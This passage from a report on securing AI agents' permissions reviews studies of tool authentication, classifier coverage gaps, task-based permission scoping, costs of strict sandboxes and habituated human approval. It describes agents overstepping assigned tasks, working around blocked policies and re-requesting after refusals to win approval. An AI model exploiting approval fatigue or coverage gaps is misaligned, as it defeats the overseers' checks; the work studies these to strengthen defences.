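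Data from running systems are scarcer. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a 2026 study in which Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found that more than 40% of 7,973 live remote MCP servers offered tools without authentication. The researchers also tested the sign-in systems of 119 servers and found at least one flaw in each.

A vendor's own check can also miss actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) reports that 36.8% of state-changing actions never reached the classifier. That figure may be out of date, because *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), published four months later, describes a classifier that receives every tool call. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning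 and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes an inquiry by the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI's agents reached systems outside the company in July 2026.

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker that checks every tool call. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised subagent could perform an average of 1.5 of the 8,100 possible actions through the broker, and all 8,100 with a shared token. The difference shows the value of full coverage, but the simulation assumed that coverage by sending every call through the broker, and it used no live model. The broker accepted a stolen token if the attacker could also present the victim's identity.

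A company could measure its gateway's coverage by comparing the gateway's log of requests with the providers' logs of new credentials, activated roles and new machines. The share of provider entries with no matching request is the share of gains in authority that the gateway missed. None of these studies made that comparison. The logs would also need enough detail, and Zhu and Wang found that public protocol documents lack nearly all the fields their own check requires.

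### Precision

If permissions fixed in advance could closely match each task, a company would have less need to watch the agent while it runs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests how closely they can match, using 600 synthetic tasks from six departments of an invented company. Each task is labeled with the permissions it needs out of a possible 15.

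Noyan's system grants a permission only if it passes three checks. A role limit sets which permissions each department may ever use. A classifier, a small language model trained on 500 of the tasks, reads the task and predicts which permissions it needs. A short list of prohibitions then stops the system from granting dangerous pairs of permissions together. To measure exposure, Noyan weighted each permission 1, 2 or 3 by risk, and the weights of all the permissions add up to 31.

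| Limits applied to the 100 test tasks | Average weight removed, out of 31 | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Role limit | 8.65 | 27.9% |
| Classifier | 26.11 | 84.2% |
| Role limit and classifier | 26.15 | 84.4% |

The 84.4% figure makes the system look better than it is, because the starting point gives every task all 15 permissions and the measure also counts removing a needed permission as an improvement. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. With the role limit and classifier together, 23% of the test tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. The role limit's extra 0.2 points came from two tasks, and it removed a needed permission from both. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed and have a precision of at least 0.90, but no version met both conditions.

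Still, knowing the task helps. The classifier removed 78.3% of the exposure that remained under the role limit alone, which is closer to what companies use now.

The prohibitions worked badly when Noyan applied them before a task began. One prohibition removes the right to make web requests from any set of permissions that also includes reading uploaded files, because an agent with both could send a confidential document out of the company. To simulate an attacker who had bypassed the classifier, Noyan applied the prohibitions to each department's full role limit. This reduced the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 57 legitimate tasks.

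| Department | Tasks | Legitimate tasks blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and Analytics | 90 | 28 | 31.1% |
| Security | 90 | 20 | 22.2% |
| Engineering | 150 | 9 | 6.0% |
| Other three departments | 270 | 0 | 0% |

Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 never used both halves of the forbidden pair. All 28 tasks in Data and Analytics needed web requests, and none needed an uploaded file. But every department may read uploaded files, so the rule blocked web requests for all 28.

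Noyan therefore proposes setting the role limit and the classifier's permissions in advance, but applying the prohibitions at runtime. The agent would keep both permissions in a forbidden pair, and the system would refuse one only after the agent had used the other. In principle this would save the 56 tasks. Noyan hasn't tested it, because the data set lists the permissions each task needs but not the order in which an agent uses them. An agent might also read an uploaded file it didn't need and lose its web access partway through the task. Muruaga's monitor already enforces forbidden pairs this way, and it reduced task completion by 8.6 to 13.9 percentage points.

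Larger models also have trouble predicting permissions. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026), which Zabolotnii cites, tested models on 120 terminal tasks by asking which files each task would need to read, write or execute. Leading models often left out permissions a task needed while granting others it didn't, so making a model generally stricter or looser would fix only one of these errors. With more reasoning, each model made its own kind of error more consistently. Splitting the work into two steps, one to list everything the task might need and another to question each entry, raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for the models that tended to grant too little.

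Sometimes there is no single correct set of permissions, because either of two permissions would be enough for the task and neither includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports that the smallest sufficient grant was not unique for about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, and for 3.2% of tasks on Google's. Ranking the options by risk level often fails to separate them. For example, Microsoft's scale puts a grant that reaches 355 operations on the same level as one that reaches 11.

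Vague instructions are another obstacle. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) tests a system that derives permissions from the wording of the task. The researchers had to rewrite instructions from an existing benchmark to get tasks that the system could allow. For example, they named the channels in a request that had mentioned only "necessary channels". An exact permission set may also allow too much. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked.

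In *Aletheia*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure excess permissions directly by removing one permission, running the task again and checking whether the result still passes its tests. If it does, the task didn't need that permission. A company could run this check on its own agents' tasks, but it would also have to remove permissions in combination, because if an agent can do a task with either of two permissions, removing each one separately makes both look unnecessary.

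### The cost of refusal

A monitor or ceiling that refuses too much gives people a reason to switch it off. Small tests have given discouraging results. In one, FAVA blocked 69 of 163 legitimate cases. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of refusal on a larger scale, running 12 coding agents on 89 programming tasks, three times each, under increasingly strict policies. The strictest policy allowed connections only to a fixed list of internet domains, made most system directories read-only and blocked administrator rights.

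Under that policy, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and average costs rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. The agent whose success rate fell least had the largest rise in cost. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade, such as a connection to a blocked site.

Before running any agent, the researchers could predict which of the other 82 tasks would have worse results under the strict policy. They ran each task's reference solution under that policy and, if it failed, wrote a new one that complied.

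| Reference solution under the strict policy | Tasks | Success with no restrictions | Success under the strict policy | Cost compared with no restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still works | 50 | 73.8% | 71.8% | 1.14 times |
| Had to be rewritten | 32 | 70.3% | 54.5% | 2.59 times |

This supports enforcing a limit at runtime, provided the company first tests it on known work. The release agent's team could replay last month's releases under a proposed limit and see which ones fail.

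The agents rarely gave up when the policy blocked them. On the 82 solvable tasks, the share of runs that ended early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%. In 200 restricted runs by one agent on two tasks, the researchers attributed 97% of the added cost to workarounds, such as building blocked software from source code. Most of these workarounds were legitimate, but they support Ray's warning that a refusal changes what an agent tries next. The agents learned of each limit only by hitting it, so an agent that knew the limits in advance might waste less effort.

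Maintaining the limits also takes staff time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolated environments as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability.

Davidovich and colleagues measured the downsides of the restrictions but not how much harm they prevented. They also ran their tests outside any working organization, so they did not measure how refusals delay services or lengthen reviewers' queues. Zabolotnii acknowledges that his own tests did not measure these effects in deployment either, and outlines a study that would. Two qualified reviewers would label real tasks in advance, and researchers would plant one fault in a copy of each. They would then compare systems with the same detectors by the harmful actions they allowed, the legitimate ones they refused and the delay they caused. The study would be most useful for choosing between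 a strict monitor and a fuller snapshot, since a snapshot refuses nothing.

### Approval

Just-in-time access often depends on a person's consent, as when the engineer approved the release agent's production role. An analyst can leave the role out of the agent's reachable set if people refuse dangerous requests, but should include it from the start if they approve nearly everything.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because most prompts concern harmless commands. Anthropic got stronger evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

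Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and professionals protecting their own systems may well refuse more often.

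An agent can also ask again after a refusal. If 13.6% of requests were refused and each decision were independent, the probability of at least one approval in two requests would be 1 − 0.136², or about 98%. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) recommends limiting repeated requests but notes that every remaining request still depends on a person who can make mistakes.

People without a software background also approve actions they never asked for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of these extra actions.

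Another group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18, but approved 66.8% of the extra actions that reached them. Fewer prompts didn't make people more careful here. The comparison is imperfect because Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group that wrote rules.

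Long-term data from code review show a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code. Between their earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Better code could explain part of this shift.

Approval can fail because the prompt doesn't show what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and counts user review as a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it named a script but not what the script would do.

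Many users approve actions in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A collector can read these settings, so a snapshot can treat those approvals as already given.

No single rate describes how well an automated approval classifier works, because the result depends heavily on how obvious the danger is. The classifier that blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test missed 81% of the violations in Ji and colleagues' deliberately ambiguous cases, according to Tallam, though Anthropic has since revised it. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure of a 17% miss rate on 52 overeager actions. Anthropic still recommends that people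 review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

A model can instead learn to predict the user's decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a model predicted 205 participants' data-sharing decisions with 85.1% accuracy overall and 94.4% for high-confidence predictions. But a model trained on habitual approvals would learn to repeat them. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a wish to get on with the task, rather than a preference for the same answer next time.

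This evidence supports computing the reachable set as though people approve every routine prompt. It is less clear whether the same holds for rare decisions, such as activating a production role. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that people think harder about larger decisions, although they may reject a plan because they want different code. A company could test this by adding fake role requests that grant no access to its approvers' normal queue. It could then record what share they refuse and whether it falls as requests become more frequent.

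### Matching the answers to conditions

Short-lived tokens raise a question of speed as well as one of approval. Tallam describes a proof by Parakhin (2026) that expiry times protect poorly against fast agents. If a service keeps accepting a token for t seconds after someone revokes the agent's right, and the agent makes v calls a second, it can make up to

v × t

unauthorized calls. At five calls a second, a token with 15 minutes left permits 4,500. If the token instead expires after n uses, the agent can make at most n calls, however fast it works. The service then has to count each use, which amounts to a small runtime check.

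The table below assumes that providers enforce their own permissions correctly.

| Condition | Answer that works | Answer that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known resource types, with rules the collector can read | Put rights to acquire in the snapshot | Recompute the graph, if the team relies on this alone | The snapshot shows the path before the agent takes it, and an update shows it only afterward |
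| Short-lived tokens | Put the token policy in the snapshot, and check each use | Recompute the graph from repeated scans | The policy is there all day, but a token may expire before the next scan |
| Open tool registry | Enforce a limit at each action, and confine the tools | Bound all possible futures | The bound has to allow for the worst tool anyone could publish, so nearly every answer is "maybe" |
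| Channels that no monitor covers | Bound possible futures from the providers' permissions, and remove the dangerous ones | Enforce a limit while the agent runs | The monitor never receives the request, but the provider still checks its own permissions |
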